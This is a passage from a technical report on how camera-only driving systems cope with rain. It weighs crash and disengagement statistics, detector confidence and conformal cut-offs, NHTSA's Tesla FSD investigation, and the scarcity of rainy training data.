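Jang's work also shows that the reports depend heavily on who files them and how. Under the strictest definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's, because its rival Cruise recorded its remote staff as operators. Findings about "driverless cars" in these data are therefore findings about Waymo's cars, which have radar and lidar. The written accounts are also incomplete. Of 241 accounts of crashes with an injury recorded in a separate data field, 18 did not mention an injury, and 20 of 112 accounts of crashes with an airbag deployment did not mention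 the airbag. Companies could omit rain in the same way, so searching the text for the word would undercount crashes in rain. Looking up the weather for the place and hour of each crash would be more reliable.

### The matched comparison with human drivers

Abdel-Aty and Ding tried to make the comparison with human drivers fairer by matching crashes. For each of 548 ADS crashes in California, they selected five human crashes from the state's police records that happened at the same place, or within 5 miles on a similar road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. They then used logistic regression to estimate which features distinguished each ADS crash from its five matches. The odds ratio for rain was 0.335, with a 95% interval of 0.195 to 0.577.

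They interpret this as a lower likelihood of an ADS crash in rain than of a human one, and credit radar and the combination of several sensors. The number does not support that reading by itself, because every record in the comparison is a crash. Within either group,

crashes in rain ÷ crashes in dry weather = rate ratio × (distance in rain ÷ distance in dry weather)

so, leaving aside the model's other variables, the odds ratio is a product:

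odds ratio = (rate ratio for ADS ÷ rate ratio for humans) × (rain exposure of ADS ÷ rain exposure of humans)

where rain exposure is the distance in rain divided by the distance in dry weather. If human drivers covered 5% of their distance in rain and automated cars only 1.7%, the odds ratio would be about 0.335 even if rain raised the crash rate of both by exactly the same factor. Matching by weekday and hour does not remove this difference, because one Tuesday at 8 a.m. may be wet and the next one dry.

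Abdel-Aty and Ding write in their supplement that a direct comparison is "still not viable" because exposure differs so much between the groups. The supplement charts accident rates by weather, but these rates are crashes divided by a road's average daily traffic over the year, which doesn't show how much of that traffic drove in rain.

The estimate is also sensitive to the model. The ADS sample contains 16 crashes in rain, and a simple comparison with all the human crashes gives an odds ratio of about 0.55, so the matching and the other variables changed the estimate considerably. Crashes at dawn or dusk made up 2.6% of the ADS sample and 4.9% of the human one, yet the model's odds ratio for them is 5.25. Such a reversal is possible when the matched human crashes differ from the full set, but it is still a reason to treat the individual odds ratios cautiously. The regression also adjusts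 for crash type and injury severity. Rain may influence both, and adjusting for a consequence of rain can remove part of its effect or distort it.

Reporting rules also differ between the groups. Jang notes that federal rules require ADS companies to report incidents much less serious than those for which people call the police. Of the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, between 103 and 295 would be reportable, depending on the definition. If rain changes the ratio of minor bumps to serious crashes, the two sets of records will show different shares of incidents in rain for that reason alone.

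The result therefore does not show that automated cars handle rain better than people do. It is even weaker evidence about camera-only systems, because Abdel-Aty and Ding's explanation depends on sensors that those systems lack.

### Driver assistance and wet roads

A larger share of crashes happened in rain with driver assistance than with automated driving systems (ADS). Abdel-Aty and Ding's full collection includes 1,001 driver-assistance crashes and 1,099 ADS crashes. Of all 2,100, 11.2% happened in rain, about twice the share for human-driven vehicles. They put the gap between driver assistance and ADS at 13.65%. If that means percentage points, about 18% of the driver-assistance crashes happened in rain, compared with about 5% of the ADS crashes.

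Without distances driven for any group, the 18% could reflect wetter roads as easily as a weakness in rain among driver-assistance systems, which often rely mainly on cameras. The driver-assistance crashes come from NHTSA's national database, while the human ones are from California, which is drier than much of the country. Drivers also use these systems mostly on highways, where speeds are higher.

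*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched crash records for features that occur together unusually often. One combination it found was driver assistance, a road described as having "no unusual conditions", and a wet surface. Among crashes with the first two features, 68% were on wet roads, 6.6 times the share in the data as a whole, which works out at about 10%.

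The rule covers few crashes. Its figures imply that only about 9% of the records combined driver assistance with "no unusual conditions", whereas Abdel-Aty and Ding classed 94% of their automated and assisted crashes as having normal road conditions. "No unusual conditions" should therefore be common, and its rarity may reflect which companies filled in that field. If so, the link with wet roads could come from differences in how companies report crashes. The study also found the rule by searching through many combinations, which turns up some strong associations by chance.

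Tesla holds the data that would settle much of this for its camera-only FSD. *Article 39*, a Tesla page on FSD's safety data, acknowledges that lighting and traffic difficulty may influence when drivers choose to engage the system, which would bias comparisons with manual driving. Tesla says one of its studies partly addresses this by driving fixed routes in six European cities and reporting results separately for clear weather, rain and other conditions. Fixed routes prevent drivers from choosing easier roads, but Tesla describes these drives as structured validation, not observation of the whole fleet. A single category for rain would also still combine drizzle with downpours.

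Tesla's general safety claims are a poor substitute for a comparison of FSD in rain with FSD in dry weather. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, the company compared FSD crashes that set off an airbag with a federal rate that includes much milder crashes, and compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. Comparing rain with dry weather would avoid both problems because the cars and the definition of a crash would be the same. It would still depend on complete records, and NHTSA and the Office of Senator Markey have raised doubts about whether Tesla's are complete.

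### Driver takeovers in California

Disengagements, in which the system fails or the test driver takes manual control for safety, are much more frequent than crashes and might reveal problems earlier. California requires companies to report each one. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the annual reports include the date and location of each disengagement, a description of its cause, and each vehicle's monthly autonomous mileage.

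A researcher could use the date and location to look up whether it was raining, but monthly mileage does not show how much of the distance was driven in rain. A car that drove 1,000 miles in January may have stayed in the garage on every wet day. Spreading its miles evenly over the month would then overstate the distance driven in rain and make rain look safer than it was.

The causes given in the reports are also difficult to use. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis that found the reports very repetitive and often too brief to reconstruct what happened. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also used videos of road tests because the texts were ambiguous. A "perception failure" reported on a wet day may refer to a drop on the lens or to something unrelated to rain.

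Even the total number of reported disengagements varies widely between years and sources. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement lists 66,049 disengagements in 2018 and 1,972 in 2019, although the distance driven rose by a third. This 97% fall is more likely to reflect a change in what companies reported than in how the cars drove. For 2021 the supplement lists 8,216, whereas *Characterization and Mitigation* analysed just over 2,500 from that year's report. The two may have used different periods or definitions, but an effect of rain would have to be very large to be detectable among differences of this size.

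An additional problem with better-performing fleets is that they have few disengagements to analyze. *Reliability Analysis* puts the rate for Waymo and Cruise at around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles from December 2017 to November 2019, or 100 per million miles. If 3% of those miles were in rain and rain had no effect on the rate, only about three of the 100 disengagements would be in rain.

Test drivers decide when to take over, and a driver who is worried about a storm may take control long before anything goes wrong. The log would then contain a disengagement in rain even though there was no near-collision.

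### Near-collisions on social media

SAVeD, a collection of videos from cars with driver assistance, is one of the few public sources that include near-collisions at all. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, wrote a program that searched more than 300,000 videos on YouTube, BiliBili and Douyin for phrases such as "self-driving vehicle near miss". People then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 2,119 videos:

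| Event | Videos | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1,040 | A collision filmed from the assisted car |
| Near miss | 602 | The assisted car took evasive action |
| System error | 477 | The driver took over to correct a mistake by the system, with no crash or near miss |

For the crashes and near misses, the annotators recorded up to 27 features, including the weather, the road surface, who was at fault and when the car began to avoid the collision. The weather categories include rain but not its intensity. In the crashes, the assisted car began its evasive manoeuvre an average of 1.07 seconds before impact.

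Wet roads account for 10.4% of the incidents and snow or ice for 2.5%. These percentages cover only incidents that people filmed, posted and gave searchable titles. They cannot be converted into rates, because the videos don't show how much driving in rain was uneventful. People may be more inclined to post a dramatic skid than a routine scrape in sunshine, which would inflate the share for rain. However, Zhai and colleagues excluded low-quality clips and clips in which they could not tell whether the system was on. Water on the lens may have made rainy videos more likely to be excluded for either reason, which would lower the share.

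Zhai and colleagues also report that the assisted car was more often at fault in rain and snow, on wet or icy roads, and in unlit darkness. This comparison doesn't require exposure data, because it concerns who was responsible once a crash had occurred. It still depends on which crashes were posted online, and owners may be quicker to post bad-weather crashes that reflect poorly on the software. Fault was also judged from the video and its captions, and a car that slides on a wet bend may be at fault even though its cameras worked perfectly.

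The team estimated time to collision from the video alone. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to another vehicle, and a second estimates how far away each pixel is. The change in the vehicle's average distance from one frame to the next gives the closing speed. If the estimated distance falls from 20.0 m to 19.5 m between two frames of a 30-frames-per-second video, the closing speed is 0.5 × 30 = 15 m/s and the time to collision is about 1.3 seconds. If a 10 cm error makes the later distance 19.6 m instead, the result becomes 1.7 seconds. Averaging over frames reduces such errors, but rain may degrade these distance estimates just as it degrades the driving system's own.

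SAVeD is therefore useful for studying how near-collisions unfold and for finding scenes in which to test new software. A rainy clip can show that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens, and whether it happens more often than in dry weather, requires data from cars that record all of their driving.

### What human drivers would do on the same road

Human drivers also see less and stop later in rain, so a rate ratio above 1 does not by itself show that automation handles rain poorly. The ratio should be compared with that of human drivers on the same roads. Suppose human drivers have 1.5 times as many near-collisions per kilometre in rain as in dry weather. The invented fleet's ratio of 1.9 would then be 1.25 times as high, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.0 even if the human figure is exact. Twenty rainy events would be too few to tell whether the fleet handled rain worse than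 people did.

The 1.5 is made up, like the rest of the example. Abdel-Aty and Ding's data on crashes involving human drivers cannot supply a measured value, because they also lack exposure data. The 5.2% share of crashes in rain would give a rate ratio of 1.8 if Californians drove 3% of their distance in rain, but just over 1.0 if they drove 5%.

The baseline for human drivers needs to cover the same streets and hours as the automated vehicles and use the same definition of a near-collision. National averages would not be enough, because a robotaxi that works at low speed in a city centre should have a different ratio from a commuter on a rural highway, even if their vision were identical.

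### Other reasons for a rise in rain

If a camera-only fleet had more near-collisions in rain than human drivers on the same roads, several factors besides its cameras could explain part of the difference.

Reduced grip is the most obvious confounder. Braking distances are longer on a wet road, which can turn a safe stop into a near-collision even when the cameras see clearly, and this exaggerates the effect attributed to cameras. The hours just after a shower offer a partial control because the road is still wet but no rain is falling. Spray and reflections remain, however, so the comparison isolates the effect of falling rain better than that of grip.

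Darkness also makes the effect of rain look larger wherever rain is more common in the dark months or evening hours. Comparing rainy and dry driving at the same level of light removes most of this bias. Traffic can raise or lower the figure, because rain may create queues, with more sudden stops at low speed, or keep people at home. To correct for this, researchers would need traffic counts for each road and hour.

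Other vehicles often hit automated cars, so other drivers' mistakes matter a great deal. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit (a ratio of 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human-driven cars. A rise in rear-end crashes in rain could therefore come mainly from drivers behind braking too late. Sorting events by who hit whom only partly solves this, because rain may make the automated car brake abruptly for something that isn't there. If the driver behind then hits it, the crash will look like that driver's failure.

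Slower driving hides some of the effect, because it can make up for late detection and leave the number of near-collisions unchanged. That is good for passengers, but it doesn't show that the cameras detected things just as well. Slower driving also makes the rate ratio depend on whether exposure is measured by distance or time. If the invented fleet drives 10% slower in rain, its rate ratio is 1.9 per kilometre but 1.7 per hour.

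The largest distortion may come from trips that users do not take. Suppose a system has 1 near-collision per 1,000 km in dry weather, 2 in moderate rain and 6 in heavy rain, and that its users drive equal distances in moderate and heavy rain.

| Use of the system in heavy rain | Near-collisions per 1,000 km of rain | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Switched off for 80% of the distance | 2.7 | 2.7 |
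| Never used | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The system performs equally poorly in heavy rain in all three cases, but the measured ratio halves as people stop using it in those conditions. Drivers can switch off FSD, and robotaxi companies can withdraw their cars. Waymo has suspended service after flooding, as described earlier. According to *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Pilot Hit by Weather Cancellations and Minor Crashes*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news, passengers in Austin reported that a Tesla robotaxi ended their ride when it detected incoming rain. This is a single second-hand account, but the policy it describes would keep the worst rain out of the fleet's statistics.

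### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would use cars that record all their driving, even when the automated system is off, as naturalistic driving studies do. Researchers would match each rainy drive with dry drives on the same road, at the same hour and in the same light. They would record the rain rate every few minutes from gauges or weather radar, along with the car's speed, the state of the road and the reason for each takeover or cancelled trip. This design would control for most differences in route, darkness and traffic, and would show how much heavy rain the data leave out.

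Researchers could test whether the cameras were responsible by fitting some of the cars with radar and lidar that record the scene but play no part in the driving. For each near-collision, they could compare when the reference sensors and the cameras first detected the other road user. If the cameras were late before rainy near-collisions but not on comparable rainy drives without incident, poor vision would be a likely cause. If they were on time, poor grip or another driver's mistake would be a better explanation. Rain affects lidar too, so people would have to check at least some of the events by eye.

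Such a study would need a large fleet. In the invented example, only 20 of the 143 near-collisions happened in rain and only 4 in heavy rain. Narrowing the interval for heavy rain to about 20% either side of the estimate would require roughly 100 near-collisions in heavy rain. At the same rates, the fleet would have to drive about 25 times as far to record that many.

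## Recognising a degraded camera view and responding to it

Degradation detection software checks whether a car's cameras have a poor view, so that the car can slow down, warn the driver or stop. This is harder than object detection in one respect, because the software has to work out whether something is missing from the picture.

### Blocked lenses, weather and visibility

Water or dirt on the glass is the simplest case to recognise, because it stays at the same place in the picture while the scene shifts as the car moves. Software can divide the picture into a grid and measure how much fine detail each cell has contained over the past few seconds. A cell that stays blurred while its neighbours are sharp probably has something in front of it. Clear sky and the plain side of a truck also lack detail, so the software needs either more time or labelled examples to tell them apart from a drop.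 The cars in AAA's spray test may have given no warning because their wipers cleared the glass often enough for the cameras to capture the sharp frames needed to pass whatever check the cars had.

A weather classifier judges the picture as a whole. Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, trained small networks to output 12 attributes from a single colour image. They include the type of weather and its intensity, visibility, the state of the ground, glare, road spray, and water or snow on the windshield. The team treats weather as a visual style, an idea it took from programs that repaint a photograph to look like a painting. A network first computes feature maps, each of which shows where one visual pattern occurs. The software then multiplies the maps together:

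G = X · Xᵀ ÷ S

X has one row for each feature map and one column for each of the S positions in the image. Each entry of the Gram matrix G measures how strongly the patterns detected by two feature maps occur together, averaged over all positions. G therefore describes the look of a scene without recording where anything is. This is a drawback when fog covers only part of the view, so one of the designs computes a separate Gram matrix for each region.

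The models reached an F1 score above 96% on the team's own test images and above 78% on outside datasets, with no further training. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The lower figure is the better guide to performance in a car on sale, which will encounter streets, cameras and light that were missing from the training data. The output also needs translating before a planner can use it, because the visibility attribute has only three levels, good, medium and poor, and none corresponds to a fixed detection distance. On the Virginia track, the same daytime rain shortened one detector's average detection distance for a car by 7% and another's by 45%, so no single weather label can be right for every detector.

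Visibility can also come from a direct measurement, if the software can compare similar things at different distances. Suppose a lane marking has a contrast of 0.40 with the road at 30 m, and an identical marking has a contrast of 0.30 at 60 m. If haze removes a fixed share of contrast per metre, the rate of loss is

k = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) ÷ 30 = 0.0096 per metre

Visibility, defined earlier as the distance over which air removes 95% of the light, is about 3 ÷ k, or 310 m. This method measures the clarity of the air and can miss a degraded view through the windshield. If a thin, even film on the glass halved the contrast of both markings, their ratio would not change and the estimate would still be 310 m. Worn paint on the farther marking would make the estimate too low.

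### Why confidence alone fails

A detector's average confidence score can rise when rain degrades the camera view, because the average includes only the objects it still reports. A system therefore can't rely on a fall in the average to recognise a bad view. Suppose a detector with a cut-off of 0.3 finds four pedestrians on a dry day, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. In rain, the two nearest keep their scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two drop below the cut-off. The average rises from 0.70 to 0.85, although the detector now misses half the pedestrians. Counting objects doesn't reveal the problem either, because a street with only two pedestrians would produce the same output.

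Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". They cite Oksuz and colleagues, who built a detector designed to account for its own uncertainty, chose its cut-offs on ordinary driving images and then ran it on a different dataset. Only 13% of its boxes were false, but it missed 58% of the objects. Monitoring only the quality of its boxes would have revealed little wrong.

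Recalibration, which adjusts scores so that boxes scored at 0.7 are real about 70% of the time, does not solve this. Kuzucu and colleagues found that it made scores much more accurate in simulated fog, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. Recalibration also cannot recover an object if the detector produced no box for it. Many missed objects do have very weak candidate boxes below the cut-off, but when Taylor and colleagues lowered the cut-off of YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 detector, to 0.001, it still had no matching box for 11 to 18% of the objects, depending on the conditions.

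A second sensor can reveal objects that the camera missed. If radar tracks 50 vehicles over a few minutes and the camera detects 40 of them, the camera's recall is about 80%, estimated without labelled images. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The estimate assumes that the objects radar misses are no harder for the camera to detect than those it tracks. Pedestrians tend to violate this assumption because they reflect radar weakly and also appear small in the image, so their estimated recall would be too high.

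A camera-only system has weaker ways to detect a degraded view. It can compare cameras whose views overlap, check whether objects vanish between frames, or look for lane markings where a stored map places them. Comparing cameras works well for a drop on one lens, but heavy rain or fog impairs all the cameras together, and if two cameras both miss a pedestrian, comparing them won't reveal the error.

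### Conformal risk control

Since a car cannot count its misses on the road, its developers can instead count them in advance on labelled images and choose a cut-off that keeps them within a set limit. Conformal risk control chooses the cut-off this way and gives a guarantee about images the developers have not yet seen.

They start with n labelled images, the calibration set. For each image and each possible cut-off τ, they calculate the share of real objects for which the detector has no correct box scoring at least τ. R(τ) is the average of these shares over the n images. If α is the largest acceptable average miss rate, they choose

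the highest τ for which n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

They want the highest such cut-off because raising it reduces false alarms. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the condition becomes 0.99 · R(τ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.20. The observed miss rate must therefore be at most 0.19 ÷ 0.99, which is 19/99, or about 19.2%. Here is an invented set of results for 99 images:

| Cut-off | Observed miss rate | Left side of the rule | Within 20%? |
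|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31.3% | 32.0% | No |
| 0.30 | 19.7% | 20.5% | No |
| 0.20 | 18.8% | 19.6% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 14.1% | 15.0% | Yes |

If these were the only options, the developers would choose a cut-off of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.30 also missed fewer than 20% of the objects, but the margin was too small to allow for the uncertainty of a small sample.

The correction comes from treating the new image as the hundredth member of the set. If the developers had labels for all 100 images, they could choose the highest cut-off that keeps the average miss rate at or below 20%. The expected miss rate on the new image would then also be at most 20%, provided each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one. Because they don't have labels for the new image, they assume the detector misses every object in it, which is a miss rate of 1. A 20% average allows the 100 miss rates to add up to at most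 20, so the other 99 can add up to at most 19. Assuming the worst can only lower the cut-off, and a lower cut-off never misses more objects, so the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee holds only if the images are exchangeable, meaning that the new image is no more likely than any calibration image to be the most unusual. Weather breaks this condition. A cut-off calibrated mostly on dry images is unreliable in a storm, which lasts for thousands of consecutive frames.

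The guarantee also applies only to an average over images. A budget of 20% allows the detector to miss one object in five, and the missed objects could all be distant pedestrians. It does not limit how long a miss lasts. A detector that misses each pedestrian in every fifth frame can have the same miss rate as one that misses one pedestrian in five throughout an encounter, but tracking software can fill in only the brief gaps.

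### What the guarantee cost in false alarms

Taylor's team, at Florida Gulf Coast University, dealt with the exchangeability problem by calibrating a separate cut-off for each kind of weather. They used YOLOv8x, which had been trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it, and set a maximum miss rate of 20%. They tested the method on DAWN, a small collection of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, and separately on the BDD100K dashcam images.

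| Test images | Images used to set the cut-off | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four kinds of weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same kind of weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | within 20% | 43 to 117 |

Cut-offs calibrated separately for each kind of weather stayed within the budget on average in all four kinds. A single cut-off for all weather exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the images.

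False alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image, but the upper figures come from night driving rather than rain. For DAWN's rain images, the figure was somewhere between 1.6 and 6.2. Even that is a lot for a car that processes many frames a second, though tracking would remove false boxes that appear in only one frame. DAWN also has only 187 rain images with clean labels, so using half of them for calibration provides about 93. All of them share a single rain label, whatever the rain rate.

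The method also has a practical gap, because the car must identify the weather before it can select the right cut-off. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably detect fog. If the weather classifier made an error, the guarantee would no longer hold, and there would be no warning of this.

Their proposed alternative makes the price an input. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ · p. Keeping it is the better choice when

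p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

If a missed object counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the system keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. Maximising F1 is equivalent to setting λ to about 1.8 in the study's data. F1 is commonly used to select a cut-off, though few people would choose that weighting for a car.

This rule needs accurate probabilities, and bad weather makes those less reliable too. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% limit were real, so the system underestimated them and would discard boxes it should keep. Taylor and colleagues have not yet carried out the main evaluation or added a miss budget to the new rule. For now, the method shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms well, but it is far from a finished safeguard.

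### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The most important public case about degradation detection is NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, which opened on 17 October 2024 and covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. It followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to KSL's *US probes Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2.4M cars after fatal crash*. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the alleged problem broadly, as a failure of engineering controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

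Much of the exchange that followed is confidential. Tesla argued that releasing one submission would cause it "substantial competitive harm". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's answer to a July 2025 follow-up question has no public version. By spring 2026, the case page held 55 documents, nearly all of them redacted or requests for redaction, according to *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* in the trucking magazine Land Line.

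On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which summarises the first stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

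By then, the alleged defect had narrowed to a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Under this definition, a degraded camera view is not itself a defect if the driver is warned in time. That is a sensible test for a system that relies on a driver as its backup, but it would be too weak for a driverless car.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and the analysis gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The opening summary of the new stage, NHTSA's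 second *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concerns to the updated system, raises the estimated number of vehicles to 3,203,754 and lists six more incidents for analysis.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

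### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including several about how its system recognises a degraded camera view and responds to it. In one, NHTSA asked for the time from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to the system switching off. In another, it asked for the correct detections, misses and false alarms of two Tesla programs, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with their cut-offs and the amount of fog, glare and dust in their training data. With those figures, NHTSA could judge Tesla's detector much as Taylor and colleagues judged theirs.

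NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility affected the number of real hazards the system missed. More misses would be expected if Tesla simply raised the cut-off for reacting to a possible hazard. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That suggests some room to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, though very frequent false braking in the rain would also be dangerous.

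NHTSA also asks Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any study of whether drivers still recognised the need to take over. A silent yellow message seems easier to overlook, especially for someone who trusts the car, but no public test has measured by how much.

The request that attracted the most press attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the first stage, after it had removed radar from its cars. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the emails, tests and data behind it. The contents are not public. Electrek guesses in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that they include an analysis of situations that radar detects and cameras miss. This is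 plausible, but the title is poor evidence of what the document found.

None of this, including the nine crashes, shows how FSD performs in rain. The case documents list glare, fog, dust and other "airborne obscurants". The July letter mentions rain only in a description of a video that Elon Musk had replied to, and in a footnote stating that wipers may clear "general rain". Because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, ordinary rain on the windshield mostly falls outside the investigation. Severe rain could arguably meet the definition, because wipers do not clear spray, distant haze or drops on a side camera.

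Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The answer about the softened warning was still due on 12 August. No reply from Tesla appears to be public, and the investigation seems to be still open. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would end by about September 2027. The investigation could lead to a recall, and Tesla usually fixes safety defects with a software update, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management.

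### Warning the driver

A degraded camera view has to trigger a warning by itself, because a warning issued only after the system detects an obstacle can come too late. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 20 m/s, the car covers 60 m in that time and then needs another 40 m to stop on the wet road of the earlier examples, so the driver needs the warning at least 100 m before a stationary obstacle. If rain has cut the detection distance to 45 m, the system cannot detect the obstacle early enough to give that warning.

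Early warnings are bound to include many unnecessary ones. In 1,000 hours of driving, the camera might have a dangerously poor view for 10. If the software recognises 9 of those hours and wrongly issues a warning in 5% of the other 990, drivers get about 50 false warnings and 9 justified ones. Drivers may well learn to ignore the warnings. Tesla's reasons for softening its alert are not public, but any carmaker with a detector like this one would be under pressure to soften its alerts. A better detector would relieve that pressure by reducing the number of false warnings, while a quieter alert only makes them less annoying.

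### Slowing down and pulling over

Slowing down needs no driver, and the car can do it by degrees. With the same wet-road inputs as before, the formula for the highest safe speed gives these values:

| Detection distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 93 km/h |
| 45 m | 68 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |

If the detection distance falls by three quarters, from 80 m to 20 m, the safe speed falls by only a little more than half. But the safe speed depends on the current detection distance, which the car can only estimate, for the reasons above. The car is also limited in how far it can slow down on a motorway, because at 43 km/h among others doing 100 km/h it becomes a hazard to the drivers behind, who may see no better.

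When the camera view degrades enough, stopping is safer than driving on, and a driverless car has to do it on its own. To pull over, as Waymo's early test cars did in bad storms, it has to find a safe place using the same sensors that the weather has degraded. Stopping in the traffic lane is easier but creates a stationary obstacle in poor visibility. It is best to leave the road while the cameras still work, so a car that can predict the next few minutes of rain has an advantage over one that only measures current rain.

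### Suspending service

Robotaxi companies can keep their cars off the road in bad weather. Waymo paused service twice over flooding in spring 2026, but only after its cars had driven into the water. Flooding is a different problem from a degraded view, because even a camera with clean glass may not show whether the water ahead is 1 cm or 50 cm deep. Detecting a degraded view would not have kept the cars out of the floods, but a weather warning or a flood map might have.

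A company can suspend service based on a forecast, without relying on the car's own assessment of conditions. The drawback is that this strands passengers, including some who could have travelled safely. Little is publicly known about Tesla's policy beyond the cancelled ride mentioned earlier. NHTSA asked Tesla in 2025 how its robotaxis would handle poor weather, but Tesla claimed confidentiality for its answers, InsideEVs reported.

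Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, depends on these decisions even more because it typically has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot hand control to a passenger. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. Its guide for emergency crews lists "moderate rain, fog, or snow" among the car's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which retells an Electrek report. If "moderate" has its meteorological meaning, the limit for rain is 10 mm/h on the WMO scale or 7.6 mm/h on the American one. Either would be a measurable limit. Ouattara and colleagues cite a method that estimates rain rate from fixed street cameras with an average error of 0.89 mm/h, accurate enough to tell 5 mm/h from 15. This would be harder from a moving car, because its speed changes how much rain reaches the glass.

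## Collecting and labelling driving data in rain

The software that detects pedestrians in rain and the software that judges whether the camera's view is good enough are both trained on labelled examples. Both need recordings of real rain, including heavy rain. A fleet of ordinary cars records an enormous amount of video, but very little of it shows a hazard in heavy rain.

### How rare the useful clips are

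Suppose heavy rain fills 0.5% of a fleet's video clips, and a particular hazard, such as a child running out between parked cars, appears in 1 clip in 10,000. If the two are independent, the share of clips containing both is

0.005 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million

A developer who labels a million clips chosen at random should expect half an example, and has a 61% chance of finding none.

An event that appears once in 2 million 20-second clips occurs about once in 11,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would film it about once a day. But cars cannot upload everything they film. If this fleet uploads a random 1% of its clips, the developer receives about three examples a year.

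The assumption that hazards occur independently of rain is often wrong. Children mostly stay indoors in a downpour, and if the hazard is a fifth as common then, the figure falls to 1 in 10 million. A car stalled in deep water, however, is much more likely in heavy rain than in general.

Training normally aims to reduce a network's average error over all clips, and heavy rain counts for only 0.5% of that average. Developers can repeat each heavy-rain clip 20 times, which raises the share to about 9%. However, the network then trains on the same few storms repeatedly, and may memorise them instead of learning how rain affects images in general.

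### Public datasets with real rain

Carmakers keep most of their fleet data private, so outside researchers depend on public datasets. Brophy and colleagues point out that several well-known ones, including nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, contain varied weather but often do not record it. They chose BDD100K because it labels each image as clear, overcast, cloudy, rainy, snowy or foggy.

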